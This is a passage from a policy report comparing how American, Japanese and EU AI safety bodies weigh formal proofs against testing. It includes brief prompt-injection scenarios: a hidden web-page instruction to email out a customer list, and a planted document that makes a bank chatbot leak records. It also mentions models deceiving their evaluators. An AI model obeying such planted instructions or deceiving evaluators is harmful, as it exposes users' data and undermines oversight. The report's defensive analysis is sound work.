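CAISI could have asked for stronger evidence in January 2026, when it invited public comment on how to secure AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) has five groups of questions, on threats, security practices, assessment, deployment environments, and priorities for research and policy. None mentions formal methods, proofs or formal verification.

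Several leave room for them:

- Question 2(a) asks which technical controls "could ensure or improve" the security of agents, and how mature those methods are.
- Question 3(a) asks how developers can find security weaknesses while they are building an agent.
- Question 4(a) asks by what technical means someone could limit an agent's access to its environment.
- Question 5(c) asks which research approaches deserve priority.

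A good answer to 4(a) might describe a company whose agent reads web pages and sends emails. One page contains the hidden instruction "send the customer list to this address". The company could put a small program between the agent and the mail server that allows only addresses inside the company, and use a model checker to prove that no sequence of actions can get an email to an outside address. The agent might still try to send the list, but the program would block the email. The program and its proof would cover only email, so they wouldn't prevent a hijacked agent from deleting files.

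The scope of CAISI's request makes such answers less likely. CAISI excluded risks that agents share with other software, such as errors in memory management and login systems, to focus on new risks that come from the model. Formal methods are strongest on the excluded risks. The remaining risks, including poisoned training data and models that pursue the wrong objective, are much harder to specify.

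CAISI received about 400 responses to its request for information on AI agent security. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* explains that the responses will inform CAISI's evaluations and voluntary guidelines. Even if CAISI recommended proofs in those guidelines, companies would not have to supply them.

### Standards for agents

In February 2026, CAISI started the AI Agent Standards Initiative with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research. *New NIST Initiative Aims to Promote Secure, Interoperable Agentic AI Systems* (Collins, 2026) lists its three priorities as industry-led standards with American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agents' security and identity. The laboratory also asked for comments on how an agent should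 identify itself and show what its user has authorised it to do.

Protocols and permissions are unusually well suited to formal methods. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, so its designers already have to specify which messages may follow which. A permission rule such as "an agent never acts for a user who has withdrawn permission" is also precise enough to verify. Formal methods have already succeeded with TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Researchers analysed drafts of it with automated proof tools, and in 2016 one group found that a proposed feature would let an attacker impersonate a user. The designers could fix the feature before anyone relied on it.

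The initiative's announced priorities don't include this kind of analysis. Adding it would cost little compared with evaluating frontier models, and the NSF already funds people who know how to do it.

### NIST's advice on ordinary software

CAISI is silent about formal methods, although its parent agency, NIST, has known about them since at least 2016. That year, NIST wrote a report for the White House on how to reduce software vulnerabilities dramatically within three to seven years. Formal methods were the first of the five technical approaches it discussed. The White House's cyber office recommended them in February 2024, alongside programming languages that prevent memory errors.

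NIST asks much less of developers in its minimum standards. Its 2021 guidelines on verifying software, written after a presidential order on cybersecurity, recommend techniques such as threat modelling, automated testing and fuzzing. Formal verification isn't on the list of minimum techniques. Leaving it out made sense in 2021, but is less obviously the right choice now that AI has made proofs much easier to produce.

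### The helicopter that hackers couldn't take over

DARPA has the strongest American evidence that formal methods work outside a laboratory. In 2012 it started High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a five-year programme to build vehicles that attackers couldn't take over through their software. Academic researchers had recently shown how to take control of an ordinary car's electronics, even remotely. Kathleen Fisher, who now runs ARIA, was the first manager of HACMS.

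The programme began with a small quadcopter, which a red team took over without much trouble. Engineers at Galois then rewrote the flight software in a language that rules out memory errors. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota modelled how the parts of the system fitted together and proved properties of the whole using assume-guarantee reasoning, which some of ARIA's researchers now apply to power grids. After about 18 months, the red team attacked again with full access to the source code and found no way in.

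The harder case was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Its mission computer ran Linux, which has millions of lines of code, and an attacker who found a flaw in one program might have reached all the others. Rewriting everything would have taken too long, so the team put the existing software inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and ran it on seL4, the verified operating-system kernel. The team then moved the most critical and least trusted parts into separate compartments.

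A kernel controls what every other program on the computer can use. In seL4, a program can reach a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a token for it, and programs can't forge tokens. The proofs show that the kernel's code follows its specification and that, under stated assumptions, a program without the right tokens can't alter another program's data. The camera software had no token for the flight controls, so under those assumptions it couldn't alter their data, however many bugs it had.

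In 2015 the red team got six weeks with the helicopter's system. The engineers gave the team control of one compartment from the beginning, but it could not break out. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while malicious software attacked it from the camera and an infected USB stick. The attacks damaged some subsystems but didn't affect the flight, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

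The red team's failure is stronger evidence than usual because the team had broken into the original quadcopter and the proof explains why the team's attacks stopped working. But HACMS dealt only with attacks through software, and a proof about a kernel doesn't protect against a jammed navigation signal or a missile.

### What seL4 cost

Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who verified the seL4 kernel in Australia, reported in 2009 how much work it took. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years, and the proof took about 20. Around 11 of those 20 went on seL4 itself, and nine went on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. They estimated that another similar kernel would take about eight person-years, six of them for the proof.

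The proof took 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, or about 800 lines per expert per year. Few companies would pay for that, and verifying Linux at that rate would have been infeasible. The proof found 144 bugs in the C code, in addition to the 16 that testing and early use had found.

Klein and colleagues stated from the start that the guarantee assumed correct hardware and didn't cover information that leaks through timing. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let one program infer another's secrets from how long certain operations take. The seL4 proofs remained valid, but they had never ruled out such attacks.

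HACMS is relevant to AI even though its proofs weren't about neural networks. An AI agent is a large, unpredictable program that nobody can verify, but it can run inside a verifiable compartment, as the camera software did. RAND's study of whether formal methods could secure AI infrastructure considers a related use. The comparison fails when the agent needs access to the things that need protecting. The camera software doesn't need access to the helicopter's flight controls, but people increasingly want AI agents to use their email accounts and change their code.

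### DARPA's programmes on AI and proof

Since HACMS, DARPA has applied formal methods to AI and AI to formal methods.

| Programme | Announced | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | 2017 | Give continuing assurance that vehicles and machines with learned components are safe |
| PROVERS | 2023 | Let ordinary software engineers build and maintain verified software |
| AI Quantified (AIQ) | 2024 | Find mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and can't do |
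| Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) | 2025 | Build an AI "co-author" that proposes and proves useful mathematics |

Assured Autonomy, which has ended, came closest to verifying AI itself. One test case was an experimental Boeing system that used a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line of a runway. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, specified precisely how far the aircraft could stray, then had a program search for violations in a flight simulator across many combinations of weather, time of day and starting position. It found conditions in which the aircraft left the runway. The researchers worked out the causes, retrained the network on new examples, and removed several of the failures.

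This approach is a useful compromise between proof and testing. The specification is formal, so a computer can detect failures and search for more without supervision. But the search covers only a sample of conditions, so it can't prove that the aircraft will stay on the runway.

Other teams in the programme did produce proofs for small networks. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) credits Assured Autonomy with a pivotal role in verifying systems that contain machine learning.

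PROVERS addresses the cost problem that seL4 exposed, as well as the upkeep of proofs, which can fail when the code changes. For example, if an engineer doubles the size of a buffer, a proof that relied on the old size may fail, and a company without a specialist can't repair it. DARPA wants tools that fit into engineers' normal work, check proofs whenever the code changes, and repair them as far as possible. A team led by Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, is building on seL4. Language models have made DARPA's goal much more realistic than it was in 2023.

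AIQ addresses a weakness of the tests that CAISI runs. If a model adds 1,000 pairs of ten-digit numbers correctly, an evaluator still doesn't know whether it can add any two ten-digit numbers, or whether it can add 50-digit ones. More ten-digit tests can help with the first question but can't answer the second, and testing 50-digit numbers would leave the same question about 100-digit ones. AIQ's researchers are looking for theorems, supported by measurements, that extend results on particular problems to whole classes of problems. If they succeed, CAISI could draw broader conclusions from fewer tests. This would be the most direct link between the two sides of the American effort, though CAISI's published plans don't mention it.

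The last programme, expMath, uses AI to produce proofs in pure mathematics. DARPA complained that mathematics advances slowly because people have to break problems into useful smaller results and prove each one by hand. Companies have since moved faster than a government programme could. Anthropic, for example, formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The harder part of expMath's goal is proposing results worth proving, and progress on that could also help people choose specifications.

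### Civilian research and the National Academies

The NSF supports similar work on a smaller scale. In 2023 it launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme to design systems that researchers can show, with high confidence, to be safe. The first awards came to $10.9 million. The philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures also contributed. As with Britain's Alignment Project, the total doesn't show how much went to proofs.

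Other NSF calls explicitly cover formal methods. Formal Methods in the Field requires a formal methods researcher to work with a specialist in another area, such as networks or embedded systems, so that the tools address the specialist's real problems. A 2024 call combined AI, formal methods and mathematical reasoning. These grants fund the training of many of the people DARPA's contractors later hire.

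Open Philanthropy also funded the National Academies report, which set out a research agenda for machine learning in uses where failure can kill, such as driving and medicine. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania chaired the committee. He had helped develop Verisig, an early tool for verifying machines controlled by neural networks, so he had no obvious reason to understate what the field could do.

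However, the committee wrote that scaling existing methods to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, "is not feasible". Even for image recognition, it judged verification to be orders of magnitude behind the best models in use. It called for critical research on larger networks and on new approaches that don't depend on scaling up existing methods.

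It also argued that researchers often verify the wrong property. A proof that an image classifier tolerates slight changes to every pixel is useful if an attacker is altering the image, but a self-driving car is more likely to meet fog or snow, which makes large, coordinated changes to many pixels. One suggestion is to train a second model to imitate fog and then prove that the classifier is right about every image the second model can produce. The proof's relevance to real driving would then depend on how realistic the artificial fog was.

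The National Academies committee, writing for researchers, was equally critical of testing. Most evaluations measure how accurately a model does one task, but the safety of a car or a medical device depends on how the model behaves within the whole system over years of use. The committee found little research or established practice on evaluating systems already in service. CAISI's reports have the same gap, since they describe models in simulated environments before or shortly after release. The companies that build products on those models decide what happens after that.

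### CAISI and DARPA on the four marks of weight

| | CAISI | DARPA |
|---|---|---|
| Names formal methods in its agenda | No | Yes, in several programmes |
| Employs people to work on them | None known | A few programme managers, while contractors do the research |
| Funds them | No known grants | Yes, for many years |
| Accepts or requires proofs | Could accept one, can't require one | Requires them in some of its own projects |

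CAISI's row of blanks is partly due to its budget. An agency with $10 million a year and orders to assess new Chinese models quickly can't also pay for research that may take a decade. It could still ask developers whether they have verified the software that contains their agents, which would cost almost nothing. The January request came close to this question but did not include it.

DARPA's influence on AI companies is indirect, since it pays contractors and has no authority over anyone else. Its advantage over ARIA is that it belongs to a defence department that buys aircraft, software and AI systems on a vast scale, and military buyers could make proofs a condition of a contract. HACMS showed that suppliers could meet such a condition for a helicopter's software, but nobody could yet meet one for the behaviour of a large language model.

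## Why does Japan's institute concentrate on evaluation guides?

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) mainly writes guides that help companies test the AI products they build and sell. It has a small staff and no power over developers, and the government expects it to encourage the use of AI as well as make AI safer. Its published plans don't mention formal methods, although three of its five partner organisations have worked on them.

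### Where J-AISI sits in government

The Japan AI Safety Institute's (J-AISI's) job is to study AI safety, examine ways of evaluating it and develop standards. The Cabinet Office and 12 other ministries and agencies, from the police to the agriculture ministry, decide the institute's policies together, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

The institute's secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that works on cybersecurity, software and digital skills. In March 2026 the institute had about 30 full-time and part-time staff. For research it relies on IPA and four other partners: the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), the National Institute of Informatics (NII), and RIKEN, a large general research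 institute.

J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules for handling information, and says its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. Limits on civil servants' pay make it hard to recruit AI specialists. J-AISI also reports that users find its work easier to apply when it covers the use of AI, "rather than just digging deeper" into safety.

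These conditions favour guides, which a small team can write by reviewing published research and asking ministries and companies for comments. A formal methods programme would need specialists whom J-AISI would struggle to hire, and its results would be of little immediate use to most of the companies the institute serves.

### The evaluation guide

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) published its main guide in September 2024 for companies that develop AI systems or build them into products. The guide mostly covers systems based on large language models. J-AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) lists the guide's ten "perspectives", and the guide suggests questions for each.

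| Perspective | Example of a question, shortened |
|---|---|
| Toxic output | Does the system refuse to give information useful for terrorism? |
| Misinformation and manipulation | Do different systems give the same answer to a factual question? |
| Fairness and inclusion | Does an answer change with a person's race or gender when it shouldn't? |
| High-risk and unintended use | Is the output still harmless when someone uses the system for the wrong purpose? |
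| Privacy | Could someone identify a person by combining several answers? |
| Security | Do defences against a typed attack also work when the text is inside an image? |
| Explainability | Does the system show the basis for its answer? |
| Robustness | Does it give consistent answers to similar questions? |
| Data quality | Is the training data accurate and free of malicious programs? |
| Verifiability | Do logs and model cards exist? |

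Answering most of these questions requires a test, and some of the tests are weak. Comparing two systems' answers to a factual question, for example, can miss a mistake that both learned from the same web pages.

In July 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) extended the guide to AI agents. Its summary of the new edition, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド (第1.20版) 概要* (2026), explains that the team collected more than 200 risk descriptions from 34 documents. The team then added two perspectives, agents' autonomous behaviour and their interaction with the outside world. Under the new edition, companies should check, for instance, that a person can stop an agent that is doing something abnormal with files it could delete.

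The guide doesn't set pass marks for its questions. Companies on a J-AISI task force, including NTT, Fujitsu, NEC and Microsoft, reported that the lack of clear thresholds left practitioners unsure of their decisions and could delay the adoption of generative AI. They also found it hard to show that spending on AI safety pays off. They asked for clearer standards, examples and better tools, and the published summary doesn't mention proofs.

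### What "verifiability" means in the guide

A company could fully meet the standard in the guide's tenth perspective by keeping records, without any formal proof. In the English edition of March 2025, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) tells readers to make it possible to verify "how the system is operating" and how people developed it. The records include logs of the system's behaviour, along with system cards, model cards and data cards, which are short documents that describe each part. J-AISI is concerned that without such records, nobody could find the cause of a failure or prevent it from happening again.

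The 2026 edition also uses "verification" in the broad engineering sense. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests verifying an AI agent's design by checking its documents and permission settings against a checklist, and validating the system with trial runs, simulated attacks and tests of the stop button.

Some items on the checklist would be much better handled by a proof, such as whether an agent that controls a physical device can get around the device's safety measures. Suppose a warehouse robot must not move while its safety gate is open. A reviewer reads that the agent running the robot has no permission to switch off the gate sensor, and ticks the box. But the agent is allowed to put the robot into maintenance mode, which ignores the sensor, and to send it movement commands in that mode. Each permission looks reasonable, but together they let the agent move the robot while the gate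 is open. A model checker would try every sequence of permitted commands and find the unsafe one.

### The red teaming guide and the open-source tool

J-AISI's second main guide covers red teaming. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety (Version 1.10) Summary* (2025) divides the work into 15 steps, from getting a budget to checking that the fixes worked. The red team first writes risk scenarios based on the system's design, how people use it, what information it must protect, and the perspectives in the evaluation guide. It then turns each scenario into specific attacks.

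For example, a bank might have a chatbot that answers staff questions by searching internal documents. The bank needs to protect customer records, which the chatbot might reveal to someone who isn't allowed to see them. An attacker could plant a document containing hidden instructions, then ask a question that makes the chatbot retrieve it. J-AISI tried its method on this type of system because Japanese companies are likely to use it, and added detailed instructions and sample reports to the guide in March 2025.

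Companies still found it hard to turn the guides into tests, so in September 2025 J-AISI released an open-source tool with ready-made test questions that companies can adapt to their own products. Users on the task force wanted more questions for particular industries and for Japanese conditions. They also suggested using several AI models as graders, since a single one may be biased. Another suggestion was to examine a model's internal workings, though the task force expected this to be difficult and expensive.

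The task force also consulted four experts on business and law. They recommended, among other things, that companies be able to use their evaluation results as evidence of reasonable care. This would give companies a reason to run the tests. In principle, it would also give them a reason to verify the software around a model, because a proof that an agent can't reach customer records would be good evidence of care.

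### Standards

J-AISI has more direct influence on standards than on research. Its staff help run Japan's committee for SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, and chaired the groups that drafted two Japanese versions of SC 42 standards. SC 42 is working on how to certify AI systems, on functional safety (preventing dangerous failures of equipment) and on testing methods such as red teaming.

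J-AISI could bring formal methods into its work through standards, without a new research programme. A draft from ISO/IEC, the joint standards system that includes SC 42, gives guidance on verifying and validating AI systems, "including formal methods, simulation and evaluation". Functional safety engineers already know about formal methods, since their main international standard for electronic systems recommends them most strongly where a failure would do the most harm. J-AISI could refer to the ISO/IEC guidance in its own guide with little extra work.

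### The partners' 20 projects

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) gives the clearest picture of the wider network. It catalogues 20 entries from the five partners. Several entries combine different kinds of work, so the table below counts each by its main output.

| Main kind of work | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, attacks and test data | 9 | Questions that a model should refuse, automated red teaming |
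| Building or improving AI systems | 5 | Training on private data, checking answers against the web |
| Surveys, training and cooperation | 4 | Survey of AI security, courses in digital skills |
| Guidelines and standards | 2 | Guides to AI quality and data quality |

None of the 20 entries mentions formal verification, theorem proving or model checking. All six entries from NII concern the safety testing of language models or the data for it. In one, 12 systems answered 183 risky questions and three experienced people graded each answer, for a total of 6,588 judgements. By the 3/n rule, even a system that passed all 183 could still fail on up to about 1.6% of similar questions.

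RIKEN's entry on reliable machine learning comes closest to formal methods. Its goals are to explain the mathematical principles of machine learning and to develop "algorithms with theoretical guarantees". Much of it concerns weakly supervised learning, or training a model when good labels are scarce.

Suppose a shop has some reviews that it has confirmed are fake and a large pile that nobody has checked. It knows that 10% of the unchecked reviews are fake. Its detector flags 80% of the confirmed fakes and 17% of the unchecked reviews. If r is the share of genuine reviews that it wrongly flags, then

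0.17 = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × r,

so r is 10%. The shop has measured its false alarms without confirming that a single review is genuine. A training algorithm can use the same equation to reduce its errors, and theorists can prove that, under certain conditions, the result approaches the best the method can achieve as the data grows.

Such a guarantee covers the average error on data from the same source, so it doesn't ensure that any particular review is judged correctly. It also depends on its assumptions. If only 5% of the unchecked reviews are fake, the true false alarm rate is almost 14%. RIKEN's work is therefore closer to the British alignment team's theorems about training than to formal verification.

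Another RIKEN entry uses a state diagram, which a model checker could work with. To study how voice assistants collect personal information, researchers held automated conversations with them and diagrammed the states each conversation could reach. But they could observe the assistants only from outside, so the diagram, and any proof based on it, may miss states that none of the conversations reached.

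### Japan's experience with formal methods

The partners have more experience with formal methods than the catalogue shows. IPA promoted formal methods to ordinary software companies in the early 2010s, when its Software Engineering Center surveyed how industry used the methods and published training material. AIST had a research centre for system verification in the 2000s. NII has taught model checking and formal specification to working engineers for about two decades.

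Much of this effort went into writing precise specifications, often without proofs. The best-known Japanese example is the contactless payment chip in mobile phones. Engineers at FeliCa Networks wrote its specification in VDM++, a language with an exact mathematical meaning, and then tested the chip's software thoroughly against it. Even without a proof, a precise specification helps engineers find gaps in the design and gives testers a clear definition of failure.

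IPA also runs Japan's certification scheme under the Common Criteria, the international rules for evaluating the security of IT products. At the highest of the seven standard levels of assurance, a manufacturer has to supply a formally verified design. Few products are certified at that level, but IPA, which hosts J-AISI, has a procedure for accepting proofs as evidence.

### Proved safety rules for automated driving

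Japan's most relevant research project, ERATO Metamathematics for Systems Design, began at NII in 2016 under Ichiro Hasuo, a computer scientist who uses logic and category theory. It aimed to extend formal methods from software to physical systems such as cars, whose positions and speeds change continuously. Automated driving became its main application.

The team built on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules that researchers at the company Mobileye proposed in 2017. One rule sets a safe following distance. Suppose two cars are both travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The car in front can brake at no more than 8 m/s². The automated car behind takes up to one second to react, keeps its speed during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s² or harder. A car that brakes at a rate b from speed v travels v²/2b before it stops, so:

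- The front car travels at least 30²/16 = 56.25 metres.
- The rear car travels at most 30 + 30²/12 = 105 metres.

The rear car needs 105 − 56.25 = 48.75 metres more than the front car to stop. In this worst case, the rear car is at least as fast as the front car until it stops, so the gap is smallest at that point. If the cars start more than 48.75 metres apart, they cannot collide. Mobileye's full rule also allows for the rear car speeding up before it reacts.

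The proof covers every way the front car could brake within its limit, but not a front car that hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once.

An automated car sometimes has to reach a particular place as well as avoid collisions. If it develops a fault, for example, it may have to cross a lane of traffic and stop on the hard shoulder. In 2022, Hasuo and colleagues, including engineers from Mazda, published an extension of RSS that covers goals like this. They split a manoeuvre into stages, such as changing lane and then braking, and work out what must be true at the start of each stage for it to succeed safely. They then combine the stages in a proof, which gives a condition on the cars' positions and speeds under which the car reaches the shoulder without a collision.

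The driving system can be an unverified neural network. A simple monitor, like the gatekeeper in ARIA's battery example, switches to the proved manoeuvre before the condition stops being true. Hasuo's team had worked this out in theory for cars two years before ARIA published its plan.

Such rules are well suited to J-AISI's newer interest in robots and other physical devices, though they don't transfer to chatbots, because advice has no equivalent of a safe distance. J-AISI has a working group on robotics, expects AI in robots to create new safety problems, and tells companies to control the physical devices that agents operate. NII could contribute proved rules for those devices, which would complement its six projects on testing.

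### Who pays for tests and who pays for proofs

Two public funders support most of this work. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which mainly pays for basic research, funded Hasuo's project through ERATO, its programme for large projects under a single director. JST and France's national research agency have also supported CyPhAI, a project on formal methods for physical systems that contain AI. Kohei Suenaga of Kyoto University leads the Japanese side. Japan's public money for formal methods in AI therefore comes through general research programmes rather than the AI safety institute.

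The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO) is closer to industry. It commissioned the AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメント リファレンスガイド 第1.2版* (2023), a reference guide to the quality of machine learning, and later a project on AI safety. For this project, researchers interviewed 28 companies about why generative AI is easy to demonstrate but hard to turn into a working service (AIST, 2025).

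AIST and its partners released guidelines, test procedures and data in May 2026. PR Times' *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026), which describes this work, lists no formal methods among the main results. One team studied what should happen when a doctor and an AI system disagree about a medical image. It found that people who make the final decision may misjudge how accurate the AI is, which affects how they use it.

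Another team built a test environment for AI that watches over people at home or in care. Real falls are rare and private, so the researchers combined recordings from a mock home with simulated falls. Testing is sensible here because a fall has no formula as simple as the one for braking distance, and a system that misses falls needs more examples of them.

The division between the two funders helps explain J-AISI's choices. Its guides draw on applied research funded by NEDO, which already comes as checklists and test data. Before the guides could use the research funded by JST, someone would have to turn theorems about cars into instructions that an ordinary company could follow.

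### The 2025 AI law and plans for a larger institute

Japan's AI law took full effect on 1 September 2025. It is mainly meant to promote the development and use of AI, and it contains no penalties for developers. The government can investigate problems such as deepfakes, with technical help from J-AISI, but the law doesn't require companies to supply test results or proofs.

In December 2025, the cabinet adopted a plan under this law that calls for J-AISI to double its staff immediately, to about 60 people. The institute also intends to evaluate models itself, first building a facility for independent evaluation and then using it to study how people could misuse frontier models. This would be a big change for an organisation that has mostly told others how to run tests. J-AISI signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, but its account of the agreement doesn't mention access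 to unreleased models.

In June 2026, about six months after adopting the plan, the government released a draft revision to keep up with advances in AI. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that the draft highlighted the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The government wanted to work more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers. The risk of such attacks gives J-AISI a strong reason to test models' hacking skills. It is also an argument for verified software, which Japan has the expertise to build.

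News reports from late 2026 suggest that Japan is moving toward more testing and cooperation, without binding commitments. In October, J-AISI held its first joint technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart, which presented its work on red teaming (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). In November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for closer cooperation on AI safety at a summit in France but did not sign the final document (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*).

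### The four marks of weight

J-AISI doesn't mention formal methods in its account of its work or in its plans, and its partners don't mention them in the catalogue. In J-AISI's main guide, "verifiability" refers to logs and documents.

None of J-AISI's six teams works on formal methods, and the institute isn't known to employ a specialist in them. It could ask NII, where Hasuo works, for help without hiring anyone. The planned doubling of staff would let it recruit a specialist, but the stated priority is evaluating models.

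J-AISI has no known grants for formal methods. JST has funded them for years, including their use on systems that contain AI.

J-AISI can't require a proof from a developer. A company could offer one when answering several of the guide's questions about agents, particularly those on permissions and physical safety devices, but the guide doesn't suggest doing so. IPA, in its separate role as a certifier of security products, requires formal verification at the highest level of assurance.

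## Does the EU ask AI developers for tests or for proofs?

The EU asks the developers of general-purpose AI models for tests. Its AI Office can legally require them, which gives it more power than the British, American or Japanese institute, but no rule it enforces calls for a formal proof. Formal proof is more established for narrower systems. An international standard explains how to use formal methods on neural networks, and the EU's aviation regulator has worked with a manufacturer to verify a neural network that predicts when aircraft bearings will wear out.

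### The duties in Article 55

The AI Act largely determines what the AI Office, part of the European Commission, works on. While UK AISI can choose which risks to study, the AI Office has to check whether companies are meeting duties that legislators agreed in 2024, so it needs methods that suit those duties.

Under the EU AI Act, the strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Article 55* requires their developers to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from cyberattacks. The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include adversarial testing (red teaming), but the article doesn't mention proofs.

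These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can now request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. In July 2026, the EU AI Office (2026) was recruiting technology specialists to help supervise companies and enforce the Act.

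### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the code's safety and security chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Most leading developers signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

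The chapter is part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Before releasing a model, a developer has to identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. The analysis uses several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Information from outside the model | Research papers, past incidents, signs of tampering in the training data |
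| Model evaluations | Benchmarks, red teaming, human uplift studies |
| Risk models and estimates | Scenarios for how harm could happen, with its probability and severity |
| Independent evaluation | Tests by qualified outsiders |
| Monitoring after release | Reports of incidents and near misses |

A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training.

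The Code addresses weak elicitation, the failure to bring out a model's full ability. Developers have to match the resources of the people who might misuse the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A company testing whether its model can break into a network should therefore give it the tools and computing time a serious attacker would have. The company should also look for signs that the model is deceiving its evaluators.

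The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access outside evaluators should receive, including to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, and versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers can skip external evaluation if their model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if they looked for suitable evaluators and couldn't find any.

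These testing rules are demanding, but each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two companies could get the same result from the same test and reach different decisions about release. The AI Office would then have to judge whether each company's reasons were good enough.

### Would a formal proof count?

A developer could use a proof as evidence of compliance, but it couldn't replace the tests. The Act lets companies show compliance by means other than the Code, and Samwald and colleagues encourage new methods. They say a developer advances the state of the art if it achieves "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" more efficiently by alternative means. But Article 55 of the Act requires adversarial testing, and a voluntary code can't remove a legal duty, so a company with a perfect proof would still have to do this testing.

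The Code comes closest to formal methods in its list of possible safeguards. Alongside familiar measures such as filtering a model's outputs, it lists techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees about the model's behavior. This wording closely resembles that of the guaranteed safe AI framework, whose co-author Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code. However, the Code lists these techniques only as an example of a safeguard, and nobody can yet supply such a guarantee for a frontier model.

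A proof about the software around a model is more realistic. The drafters accept that a model's risks depend partly on the system it runs in, so they ask developers to consider that software too. If a company proved that its servers never send the model's weights to an outside address, the proof would be good evidence that the company meets its duty to protect the model from attack. The company would still have to test whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

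Developers also have to send the AI Office a report that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what conditions the explanation would stop holding. Such a report is close to a safety case. A proof would fit well in it because a proof has explicit assumptions, and the developer could list the failure of any of them as a condition.

One passage lets developers use less advanced methods if those methods can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. The drafters probably meant something simpler than a proof, such as a quick test that a weak model fails so badly that nobody needs to run a better test. Read strictly, though, the passage would set an even higher standard, because only a proof could rule out a risk conclusively.

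### The €9 million tender

The AI Office is also paying outsiders to help it test models. Its €9,080,000 tender is divided into six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the value of each lot.

| Lot | Value |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million |
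| Cyber offence | €2 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), describes similar work for the first five lots. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how each kind of harm could happen and what level of capability should cause concern. They then build evaluations, add suitable public ones, and write a standard procedure for using them. The Office can also order red teaming and uplift studies as needed. The notice doesn't mention formal methods.

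The Commission will keep the new evaluations private, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training and the results should be more reliable. The workshops will also give the Office its own thresholds, so it won't have to rely entirely on criteria that companies set for themselves.

FAR.AI leads the group that won the CBRN lot and will spend three years on it, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). It will also do red teaming for the manipulation lot as a subcontractor. SecureBio, one of its CBRN partners, had already won a contract from CAISI for biological evaluations (SecureBio, 2026), so American and European officials are buying tests from the same specialists. The consultancy Technopolis Group, which had helped the Office prepare the Code, won the lot on sociotechnical risks with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO.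 That project runs to the end of 2028.

Formal methods would have been most useful in the lot on loss of control, because engineers can verify the software that confines an AI agent. But building that software is the developer's job. The AI Office has to find out how dangerous a model is, which requires tests.

### High-risk systems and ISO/IEC 24029-2

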